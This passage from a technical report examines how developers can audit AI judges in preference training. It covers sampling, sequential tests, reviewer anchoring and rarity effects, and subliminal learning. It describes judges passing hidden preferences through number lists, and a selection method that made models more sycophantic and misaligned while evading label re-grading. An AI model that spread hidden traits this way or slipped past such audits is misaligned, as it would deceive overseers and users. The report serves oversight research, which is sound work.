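where η sets how far the threshold moves at each step. This holds for any sequence of decisions, even if the AI changes over time or the confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the auditor is always right.

The method did well at screening for unsafe responses, where confidence was informative. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average confidence that a response was safe was 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones. In the running example, however, the method would take far more work than a spot-audit. If every disagreement counts as an error, there are 25,000 errors. To leave only 10% of them unaudited, people must re-grade at least 22,500 verdicts, even with perfect confidence scores.

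The remaining 2,500 unaudited errors could include every verdict decided by the rare bias. The guarantee treats all errors alike, and a judge that always prefers loyalty to the employer is likely to be confident in those verdicts. If it is, those 100 verdicts would receive only random spot-checks. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing at least one is 63%, the same as in a simple random audit of 1,000. Counting only biased verdicts as errors doesn't help, because with 100 errors and γ = 1% the bound on the gap exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

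A diffuse bias is easier to detect by auditing low-confidence verdicts, because it most affects evenly matched responses, where a judge should be least certain. If low confidence does identify such pairs, the deference tilt among them is the full 3 points, and detecting it takes about 4,400 re-grades, compared with 4,900 to 8,700 across the whole dataset. The reduction is useful but modest, because people and the judge also disagree more often on close pairs.

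### Drawing the sample after the judge has finished

All these estimates require the developer to sample verdicts at random with known probabilities. If reviewers pick the verdicts that stand out to them, nobody can tell how many other verdicts each one represents. The developer should also draw the sample only after saving the judge's verdicts in a fixed file. The developer can then use those verdicts in sampling, for instance to balance the sample across the judge's choices, and nobody can adjust the judge's verdicts to suit the sampled prompts.

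Arawjo warns against even informal adjustment of the judge, such as rewording its instructions after looking over its disagreements with the human labels. Such changes make the judge fit the labelled items better than the rest, so the correction underestimates its errors. A developer therefore needs one set of human labels for improving the judge and a separate set for auditing it. If an audit leads to a change in the judge, the re-grades from that audit become development data, and the new judge needs a new audit sample.

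### Audits that continue through training

During reinforcement learning, re-grades arrive in batches, and the developer wants to stop training as soon as the re-grades reveal a bias. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for repeated checks. Checking ten times at even intervals, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each check, raises the overall rate to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm.

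An *anytime-valid* test avoids the problem by keeping a running score, like the wealth of a gambler betting that the judge favours deference. The score starts at 1. It grows by a fraction β each time the judge picks the deferential response and the reviewer picks the other, and shrinks by β each time the reverse happens. If the judge has no tilt, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who declares a bias at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check.

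To test for a tilt in either direction, the auditor can put half the stake on each. Suppose the judge has a 5-point tilt, so that 60% of the discordant verdicts go towards deference, and β is 0.2. Reaching 20 then takes about 750 re-grades on average, and over 1,000 in about one audit in five. A test with a fixed sample of 780 has an 80% chance of detecting the same tilt. The auditor rarely knows the best β in advance, so practical methods spread the stake over many values, which makes the test somewhat slower.

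Estimating a rate precisely at every moment takes more human labels than testing for a tilt. Gao and colleagues combine anytime-valid intervals with adaptive sampling, which uses earlier re-grades to find where human labels are hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. A simple random sample of fixed size needs at most about 385 for an ordinary interval of that width, so in this case being able to stop at any time adds more labels than the adaptive sampling saves.

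Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each new topic based on earlier results. Their test checks whether the AI performs below a set standard on any sizeable group of prompts, and it sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. It can finish that quickly only when failures are frequent within the group, and detecting a slight bias would still take hundreds of re-grades. If the search finds nothing, that shows the AI meets the standard only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any failure that existed.

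Gao and colleagues assume that all items come from one fixed distribution, so their interval has no clear meaning if the policy's responses change during the audit. The betting test's limit on false alarms still holds whatever the policy writes, as long as an untilted judge's disagreements remain equally likely to go either way.

The test loses power if the tilt appears late, which could happen if the policy only later begins to produce responses that trigger it. With β = 0.2, 800 re-grades without a tilt typically leave the auditor with less than 2% of the original stake, and recovering the loss takes about another 800 with the 5-point tilt. Zhou and colleagues therefore include versions of their tests that allow for a change partway through. A simple version divides the stake among ten bets that start at different points in training. A bet that starts when the tilt appears has only a tenth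 of the stake, which adds about 460 re-grades to the average time to detection, compared with about 800 for the single bet.

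## Can reviewers recognise a value bias in the verdicts they re-grade?

Human reviewers make errors too, although the sample sizes so far were mostly calculated using their grades as the standard for measuring the judge. Reviewers disagree with one another, and they may overlook the judge's bias or even share it.

### How often people agree with one another

For *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, annotators compared two AI responses to each of 300 prompts and could declare a tie. They agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, above the usual 60% to 75%.

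If every pair has a correct answer and reviewers err independently, their agreement rate shows how often they err. Two reviewers who each err with probability e disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Ignoring ties, 80% agreement implies that each reviewer errs on about 11% of pairs, and 60% agreement implies 28%. Even a perfect judge would disagree with a reviewer on the 11% of pairs that the reviewer gets wrong. In the running example, the judge and reviewers disagree on 25% of pairs, so if reviewers err on 11%, the judge is wrong on about 18%. If reviewers agreed with one another on only 75% of pairs, the judge would be as accurate as a reviewer.

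If two people independently grade the same 500 pairs and agree on 80%, e is probably between 9% and 14%. Grading every pair twice would be wasteful whether the bias is rare or slight. If reviewers recognise half of biased verdicts, a second reading raises the chance of catching a given biased verdict from 50% to 75%, but using that time to read new verdicts doubles the expected number of catches.

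People agree less when a question calls for interpretation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts coded 100 AI replies to users who had disagreed with the model. The experts agreed 77.5% of the time overall, with a kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.91 for whether the reply contained an explicit apology, but only 0.54 for whether the model had maintained, modified or given up its claim. Judging deference is closer to judging what the model did with its claim than to spotting an apology. Asking a specific question helps. The annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* checked each response for one named violation and reached a kappa of 0.76.

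When a reviewer disagrees with an AI judge's verdict, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when language models disagree with human coders, it is mostly on texts that the coders also disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and an AI judge matched people best where they agreed with each other. Auditors should still keep the pairs that people disagree about, because a slight bias has the most effect on those.

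On contested moral and political questions, there may be no correct grade. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students in machine learning rated 100 AI responses on a scale from 1 (strongly reject the limitation) to 5 (strongly endorse it). They gave the same rating to 56% of the responses and came within one point on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. They gave the same rating to only two of the 11 responses from GPT-4o. The kappa is lower than in the other studies, but the five-point scale may explain part of the difference.

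The AI judge gave the same rating as one student on 80% of responses and the same as the other on 62%. An audit by the second student would therefore have recorded almost twice as many disagreements as an audit by the first. Neither student is more accurate, because there is no answer key for how far a state may limit a right. The developer has to decide whose views the judge should match, or write a standard into the grading instructions, before auditors can call such disagreements a bias.

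### When reviewers see the judge's verdict

People who see an answer before giving their own tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20. One group worked unaided, and three others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text attributed to an AI, or as highlights in the interface. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose.

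| Annotators who had to choose the label | Working unaided | Shown GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

GPT-4 looked much more accurate when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided ones. The people who had seen the suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

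The experiment is fairly close to grading AI text, because people interpreted passages by subjective criteria. But the passages were human speech, and people chose among 20 themes rather than between two responses. Some suggestions may also have reminded people of a fitting theme they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues add that experts might resist the suggestions better than crowdworkers did.

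Anchoring weakens an audit even if it removes disagreements in both directions equally. If a fraction k of the disagreements remains, the measured tilt shrinks to k times its true size, and detecting it takes 1/k times as many re-grades. In the experiment, people who saw GPT-4's labels accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the ones that people working without them had left out. If anchoring removed 70% of disagreements in the running example, a 2-point tilt would be measured as 0.6 points, and detecting it would take about 16,300 re-grades instead of 4,900.

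People who check an AI's answer also often miss errors that take thought to find. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors when they needed to apply the definitions in the instructions to find them.

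A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. Everyone saw the AI's figure, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without it. The task was also factual, whereas judging whether a verdict departs from the grading instructions is more like applying a definition than spotting swapped digits, so assuming a reviewer sensitivity of 80% would be optimistic.

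The judge's written reasons may mislead reviewers too. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

Blind re-grading avoids these problems, and it needn't take longer. In the New York experiment, unaided annotators spent 54 seconds per excerpt. Those who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79 seconds, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

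Blinding conflicts with the earlier recommendation to keep false flags down by asking reviewers whether a verdict favours an attitude that the instructions don't call for. Reviewers have to see the verdict to answer that, so they can work in two passes. In the first, they grade the pair blind and save the grade. In the second, they see the judge's verdict wherever it differs from theirs and answer the question about values. The auditor calculates the net tilt from the saved grades alone, so anchoring can affect only the second answer.

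A developer who uses another AI model as a reviewer has to hide the earlier score from that model too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* and found that an earlier score in the prompt shifted the ratings of seven. On a classification task with human labels, showing an earlier wrong label flipped about 10% of the judgments that would otherwise have been correct and blocked 48% of error corrections. Warning the models to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect.

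### When biased verdicts are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the first laboratory study of the effect missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar pattern among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-screening workload. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases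 had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two readings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew that the second was a study.

If audit reviewers' sensitivity fell to the same extent, from 88% to 70%, they would need to re-grade about a quarter more verdicts. This increase is small compared with the tripling that strong anchoring could cause.

People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they become more reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence of reluctance. When targets were rare, the average threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while the ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may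 be lower. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and very few went below 1%, where the rare bias in the running example lies.

These experiments differ quite a bit from grading AI text. They used images, and the participants knew what a target looked like, whereas a reviewer who has never thought about loyalty to employers isn't looking for anything in particular.

An experiment with written material found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had participants act as members of an ethics board and decide whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted earlier. In a version with coloured dots, the shift persisted even when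 the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger rise in reluctance when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments in which rarity made people more reluctant with feedback and less reluctant without it. Audit reviewers get no feedback on ordinary verdicts, because nobody has the correct answers. They may therefore be more likely to start flagging sound verdicts than to stop flagging biased ones. That would also weaken the audit, since raising false flags from 1% to 5% of sound verdicts roughly quadruples the re-grades needed to find a bias that decides 1% of verdicts.

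### Planting verdicts with known answers

A developer can measure reviewer sensitivity by planting verdicts with a known bias among the real ones, much as Evans and colleagues inserted known cancers. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted verdicts, their sensitivity to that kind of bias is probably between 57% and 83%. Planting sound verdicts as well, early and late in the audit, would show whether the reviewers' standard drifts.

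Planted cases can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether scattered through the task or grouped in the middle. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

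Other remedies have a weaker record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried several methods, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues note that evidence on double reading is mixed, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

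Planted verdicts cover only biases the developer has thought of, and this is their main limitation. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Reviewers who practise on planted flattery may get better at spotting it without getting better at spotting loyalty to employers. Their measured sensitivity would then overstate how well they find other biases.

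### Biases that reviewers share with the judge

Blinding and planted practice cases can't make reviewers object to a preference they hold themselves. When people graded AI text in the MultiPref and *Polyrating* studies, they shared much of AI judges' preference for longer responses.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. But people shown the exaggerated rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues used had no overall preference for flattery and mostly rejected padding. People may dislike a feature when it is conspicuous but still reward it in the ordinary responses that a spot-audit samples.

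How far people share reward models' liking for confident answers is less clear, because Fein and colleagues did not test human graders.

Replacing people with a second AI model could make the problem worse. In the *TaP* comparison, AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's F1 score was 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against people's labels. Either less random error or shared biases could explain some of this agreement, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

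A developer can test whether reviewers share a bias with the AI judge by using pairs of responses in which the instructions clearly favour one response and the other is more flattering. If reviewers who grade these pairs blind often choose the flattering response, the developer can't use their grades to detect the same preference in the judge. The developer has to determine the right answer from the instructions rather than by a vote among reviewers.

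A mixed panel of reviewers can help when its members differ on the bias in question. In the earlier example, the judge favoured deference by 5 points, but the audit measured only 2 because the reviewers favoured it by 3. If half the panel had no such preference, an audit using only their grades would measure the full 5 points. Pooling all the grades would give 3.5 points and hide the difference between the two groups. Reporting the groups separately would reveal it, although confirming a 3-point difference takes about 8,700 re-grades in total.

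The relevant groups may be defined by attitude rather than demographics. In the emissions experiment, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes and selecting a diverse group. Their results don't show how much a mixed panel would affect judgments about values.

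### Reviewers under strain

Long or distressing work might also change what a reviewer prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data of their own. The public evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that little of it concerns people who compare AI responses.

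In their illustrative calculation, if 20% of grades come from raters under strain, and strain moves those grades by 15 points, the average moves by 3 points. In an audit, that shift could make an unbiased judge appear biased by 3 points against emotional validation. The 5% audit in the running example would then have a 99% chance of reporting a bias that came from the reviewers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift during a session or change when many prompts are distressing. A developer can check its own reviewers this way by recording when they made each grade. Presenting verdicts in random order keeps a change of topic from being mistaken for a change in the reviewer. With 5,000 re-grades, comparing the first and second halves of sessions would reliably detect a drift of about 4 points, so the 3-point shift in the example could easily be missed.

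### Can people spot a planted value problem?

None of the experiments described here used the most direct test, which would be to plant a value bias in a judge's verdicts and ask reviewers to find it. The closest is a small pretest in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted flaws. Their instructions were to identify any problems, with no mention that some had been planted.

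All three readers found fault with the ethical flaw, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out, though they objected to different aspects of it. Only the programmer noticed the security flaw, and the programmer only partly noticed a logical contradiction. The result suggests that people without technical training can recognise a blatant ethical problem without a prompt. But it comes from three readers and one document, and the flaw was written into the text, whereas a judge's bias may appear only in which of two acceptable responses it picks.

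Beck and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study by Hitron and colleagues, in which people often failed to recognise gender bias in robots trained on human-labelled data.

### Showing verdicts in groups

A reviewer who sees one verdict at a time can't observe a pattern, so an auditor might show several together. This should work well for a bias that decides verdicts outright. If a page shows 20 verdicts about reporting wrongdoing and the judge picks loyalty to the employer in all of them, the pattern is easy to see. A judge that was equally likely to pick either response would do that about once in a million pages. The reviewer should still compare the page with blind human grades, in case the loyal responses were simply better. A random audit of 1,000 verdicts would contain only about one on reporting wrongdoing, so the auditor would have to gather the rest deliberately.

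Grouping helps much less with a slight bias. A judge that favours deference 53 to 47 would pick the deferential response an average of 10.6 times on a page of 20 evenly matched pairs, compared with 10 for a balanced judge, and nobody could see that difference by reading. Reviewers may also notice patterns that come from chance. A balanced judge produces a split of 14 to 6 or wider on about one page in nine, and a reviewer who considers ten unrelated features has about a 70% chance of finding at least one such split. The developer therefore needs to count how often a pattern appears in fresh verdicts before treating it as a bias.

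## Can a judge pass on a preference that no reader could see in the text?

Reviewers can count a pattern only if they can see it in the responses. Deference and loyalty to an employer are visible once somebody looks for them. But recent experiments suggest that a judge can also pass on a preference through text unrelated to it, such as a list of numbers.

Researchers call this effect *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, using one model (the teacher) to write training text for another (the student). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The researcher uses a system prompt (a standing instruction) to make the teacher prefer cats, then asks it to continue sequences of numbers. After training on those sequences, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often, even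 if the researcher has filtered out every mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not identify the animal from the numbers. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

A judge has much less room to pass anything on than a teacher has, because the student never sees text that the judge wrote.

### Choosing between lists of numbers

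Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write the lists and used the judge only to choose among them. Student and judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge scored each list c as

Δs(c) = log p(c | prompt to love cats) − log p(c | neutral prompt),

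where p is the probability that the judge itself would write the list. A list therefore scored highly if loving cats made the judge more likely to write it. The highest-scoring list became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

Each preference dataset had 50,000 entries. Training used up to 10,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student imitates the preferred lists, and up to 30,000 for DPO. Magistrali and colleagues also trained a student on the same choices with the preferred and rejected lists swapped. They asked both students 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The table shows how much more the normally trained student favoured the judge's animal than the student trained on swapped lists did. For the second round, the trained students wrote new lists, and the researchers repeated the judging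 and training.

| Judge's animal | SFT, first round | SFT, second round | DPO, first round | DPO, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Magistrali and colleagues don't state the units, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison with one another. DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions. The second round strengthened the effect of SFT but weakened that of DPO. After one round of DPO, the normally trained student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped student did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas the figure was 52%, about chance level.

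This judge had two advantages over an ordinary one. Picking the best and worst of five lists allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits per prompt, compared with one bit for a choice between two responses. Subtracting the neutral score also removed everything on which the cat-loving and neutral judges agreed, which left little except the effect of loving cats, whereas an ordinary judge's verdict also reflects its view of quality.

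Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary judge, which read two lists and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The normally trained student favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. All three are below 50%, so the students differed in the wrong direction. A judge already trained to love the animal did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but not for cats (2%). The evidence for hidden transfer through preference labels therefore depends on access to the judge's log-probabilities.

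### Scoring lists during reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge passes on a preference when the reward doesn't subtract a neutral score. They used GRPO to train two small students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, for 80 steps. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, made to favor one animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning on 400 examples. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list. The rules blocked the animals' names, and the number lists contained no letters.

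Training changes a student's taste in animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that started from the same weights and prompts. One student's judge might love elephants and the other's tigers. Let B be the average log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" across 40 questions about favourites, and let ΔB be its change during training. The measure of transfer is

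S = ½ (ΔB with the elephant judge − ΔB with the tiger judge).

Of the 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, two dropped out because the student wrote too few valid lists. Seventeen of the other 46 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning no more than about one in twenty such findings should be false. All 17 went in the judge's direction, and six of them used number lists. The combinations share students and questions, so their results aren't independent. A stricter correction that allows for any such dependence leaves 10 findings at a looser false-discovery rate of 10%.

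In the combinations that showed transfer, the relative odds of the two animal names differed by only 2% to 18% between the two students. Kim and Choi also let students answer questions freely in 12 combinations. The choice of animal appeared to shift in two of them, by less than one percentage point, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

To check that the difference between the judges was responsible, Kim and Choi scored every list with both. They called the average of the two scores c and half the difference s, and trained on

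reward = c + αs.

With α = 1, this is the original reward. With α = 0, both students in a pair train on the same reward. In the two combinations they tested, removing s reduced average transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, although the students changed about as much overall as before. The drop was almost guaranteed, because two students with identical rewards should end up the same on average, but it rules out a fault in the set-up that would have produced a gap even with identical rewards. Doubling s did not reliably increase transfer.

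In a variation more informative about ordinary judges, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores with their ranks. Transfer did not detectably change in either of two combinations, so a judge can pass on a preference through the order of the responses alone.

### Emission and absorption

For a hidden preference to reach the policy, it first has to affect the judge's scores, which Kim and Choi call *emission*. They checked whether judges with different favourite animals score the same lists more differently than judges with the same favourite animal but differently worded prompts or separate fine-tuning runs. They found emission in 45 of the 46 combinations. With invented words, it came from judges favouring strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With number lists, it came from each animal's prompt making the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, regardless of the real animal's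 size.

The lists the judge favours also have to be ones that happen to push the student towards the animal. Kim and Choi call this *absorption*. It is possible because the same weights produce all of a model's outputs, so making one list more probable slightly changes its answers to unrelated questions. For each list c, let k(c) be how strongly reinforcing it pushes the student towards "elephant" over "tiger", and let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores. One training step then changes S by roughly

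η Σ d(c) k(c),

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all lists in the step. Absorption is the correlation between d and k. If it is zero, the first step passes nothing on, however strongly the judge's preference affects its scores.

The animal's name in the prompt seems to matter more than the judge's attitude to it. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate", most of the leaning towards larger or smaller numbers remained. Transfer appeared in three of six combinations with "hate" and in five with "love". When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, emission fell to a fifth or less of its earlier level. This weakens the comparison with a real value bias, where the judge's prompt normally contains no such word. Fine-tuned judges, which have no such prompt, passed on their preference in 8 of 23 combinations. But emission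 was also much lower in judges fine-tuned on comparisons that always named both animals.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would want to avoid. One judge's prompt began "You love being rude", and its counterpart's began "You love being polite". They did the same with harsh and gentle, and with persuasive and neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The table gives the average transfer at the end of training, divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of students. Bold figures are statistically established, and negative figures mean the student moved away from the judge's preference.

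| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | **+0.95** | **+0.62** |
| Persuasive | +0.10 | **+0.51** | **+0.42** | **−0.41** |

So a judge's hidden disposition can affect a student, though not always in the judge's direction. Four of the six established effects went in that direction and two went against it. Kim and Choi attribute the two reversals to changes in absorption as the student's writing changed.

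The effects on answers were also slight. Students' implied choices, calculated from the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, moved towards the judge's preference in three combinations, by at most one percentage point. In one of these, the rude judge with Qwen and numbers, the main measure had moved away from rudeness. All the questions were about the student's own manner, so the results don't show whether it became ruder to users.

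No experiment has yet shown this in a production setting. The students had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than large commercial models. The reward was the likelihood of a text, whereas a typical judge applies a rubric or compares two answers. But the shifts appeared after only 80 steps, and neither experiment tested how large they would become in a long training run.

### What human re-grading would show

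Reviewers who re-graded pairs of these lists would have no reason to prefer either list, so they would have to guess. They would disagree with the judge on half the pairs whether it preferred elephants, tigers or no animal, so their disagreement would carry no information about the preference. Reviewer sensitivity in the earlier formulas would therefore be zero, and no number of re-grades would detect the preference.

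Counting which way the disagreements go would help only if the auditor knew which feature of the lists to check. An auditor who thought to check number size might notice that the judge picked the list with larger numbers 55 times in 100, but would have no reason to connect that pattern to elephants. The judge's choices alone would be enough to find the pattern, and adding the reviewers' random guesses would only add noise.

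Ordinary responses differ in quality, so a hidden preference could sometimes reverse a clear verdict and cause a disagreement. But in Kim and Choi's experiments, the judge's favourite animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total effect. An effect that small would be hard to detect against the 25% rate of ordinary disagreement in the running example.

A hidden trait can enter a dataset even when every label is right. Hu and colleagues used a method called Logit-Linear Selection to choose 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs in an existing preference dataset, without changing any labels. The method keeps the pairs whose existing label a model would support more strongly if its prompt told it to be extremely sycophantic. All five models they tested became more sycophantic after DPO on these pairs than after DPO on a random selection. The method's developers had reported that such pairs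 look unrelated to the trait. A similar selection made the models more misaligned.

Re-grading the selected pairs could not reveal a preference passed on through the selection itself, because the labels might be as accurate as those in the rest of the dataset. The danger is greatest where one model filters data for another, as in the Chinese preference dataset whose developers used a reward model to filter GPT-4o's comparisons. An auditor would have to compare the pairs the filter kept with those it dropped, and would still need some idea of what to look for.

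### Measuring the judge's scores before training

Kim and Choi propose measuring emission and absorption before training starts, which requires one set of responses from the starting policy and no human labels. For the dispositions, the three combinations with absorption closest to zero never showed transfer. The other nine started to move in the direction that absorption predicted, and seven of them showed established transfer at some point in training.

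Absorption predicts the final result of training less reliably. Two of those nine finished on the opposite side. Among the animals, the combination with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer across 16 pairs of students. In a subset of 35 animal combinations, transfer had a correlation of 0.49 with the part of absorption shared by different versions of a judge.

Measuring emission requires two versions of the judge, one with the trait and one with its opposite. The check can therefore show that a preference for rudeness would reach the policy if the judge had one, but not whether the judge has one, which an auditor would also want to know. The developer also has to name each disposition in advance.

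*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tests *coverage*, a measure similar to absorption. Coverage is the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired the trait. Whether it works depends on where in the network the trait travels, which is a further reason for caution. The study covers students that learn from a teacher's outputs, so it applies to judges only by analogy.

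In a small image classifier, the trait passed through the inner weights, and coverage predicted transfer across 54 conditions with a rank correlation of 0.95. Madl then gave language models a preference for a single word and removed that word from the student's training signal. The student's probability of producing the word still rose from under 0.01% to at least 50%. The teacher had also made related words more probable, and a language model's output layer links related words. In one model family, coverage predicted this trait's transfer no better than chance. In another, coverage correlated with transfer, but changing the student's starting model lowered coverage without reducing transfer. Scanning the finished student for unusually probable words nearly always revealed the preference.

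Sycophancy was the hardest case. Madl removed words of agreement and correction from the training signal, but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree specifically with false claims. Coverage gave only a weak signal. The scan detected an anomaly, but no single word accounted for it, and suppressing the flagged words did not change the behaviour. Madl concludes that no pre-training check has been shown to work for any naturally occurring trait in the study, and that a check used on the wrong kind of trait gives false assurance.

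### Using a judge from another model family

A simpler precaution is to choose a judge that doesn't share the policy's starting model. When Kim and Choi used Qwen to judge Llama and Llama to judge Qwen, emission was as strong as before, but they detected transfer in none of the 46 combinations. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, half of them from the student's own family. The other models' preferences showed up on different lists, which did not push the student towards the animal.

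But each cross-family comparison used only eight pairs of students, and by Kim and Choi's own power formula, eight pairs can reliably detect only an average effect of at least about one standard deviation. Hidden traits have also crossed between families in other experiments. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select the sycophantic pairs, and the pairs also affected Llama and Qwen students. In Madl's experiments, the preference for a single word passed fully to a student that another organisation had trained independently. A judge from another family probably reduces the risk in reinforcement learning, but it isn't a guarantee, especially if the judge also selects the data.

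### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE that tries to put a dataset's hidden trait into words. It searches for the system prompt under which a model would best predict the data. For text written by a teacher with prompt s*, the average prediction error under another prompt s is

constant + KL(responses under s* ‖ responses under s).

The KL divergence is zero when s = s*, so a perfect search would recover the teacher's prompt. No known method can search all possible prompts, so SALVE first optimises a block of numbers that replaces the prompt inside the model. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

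On number lists from teacher models with a preference for one animal, the prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that SALVE builds on did so in 7, and seven other methods did so in none. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had barely changed the student, so a positive result doesn't show that training will pass the trait on. When Hu and colleagues diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration at which students began to change.

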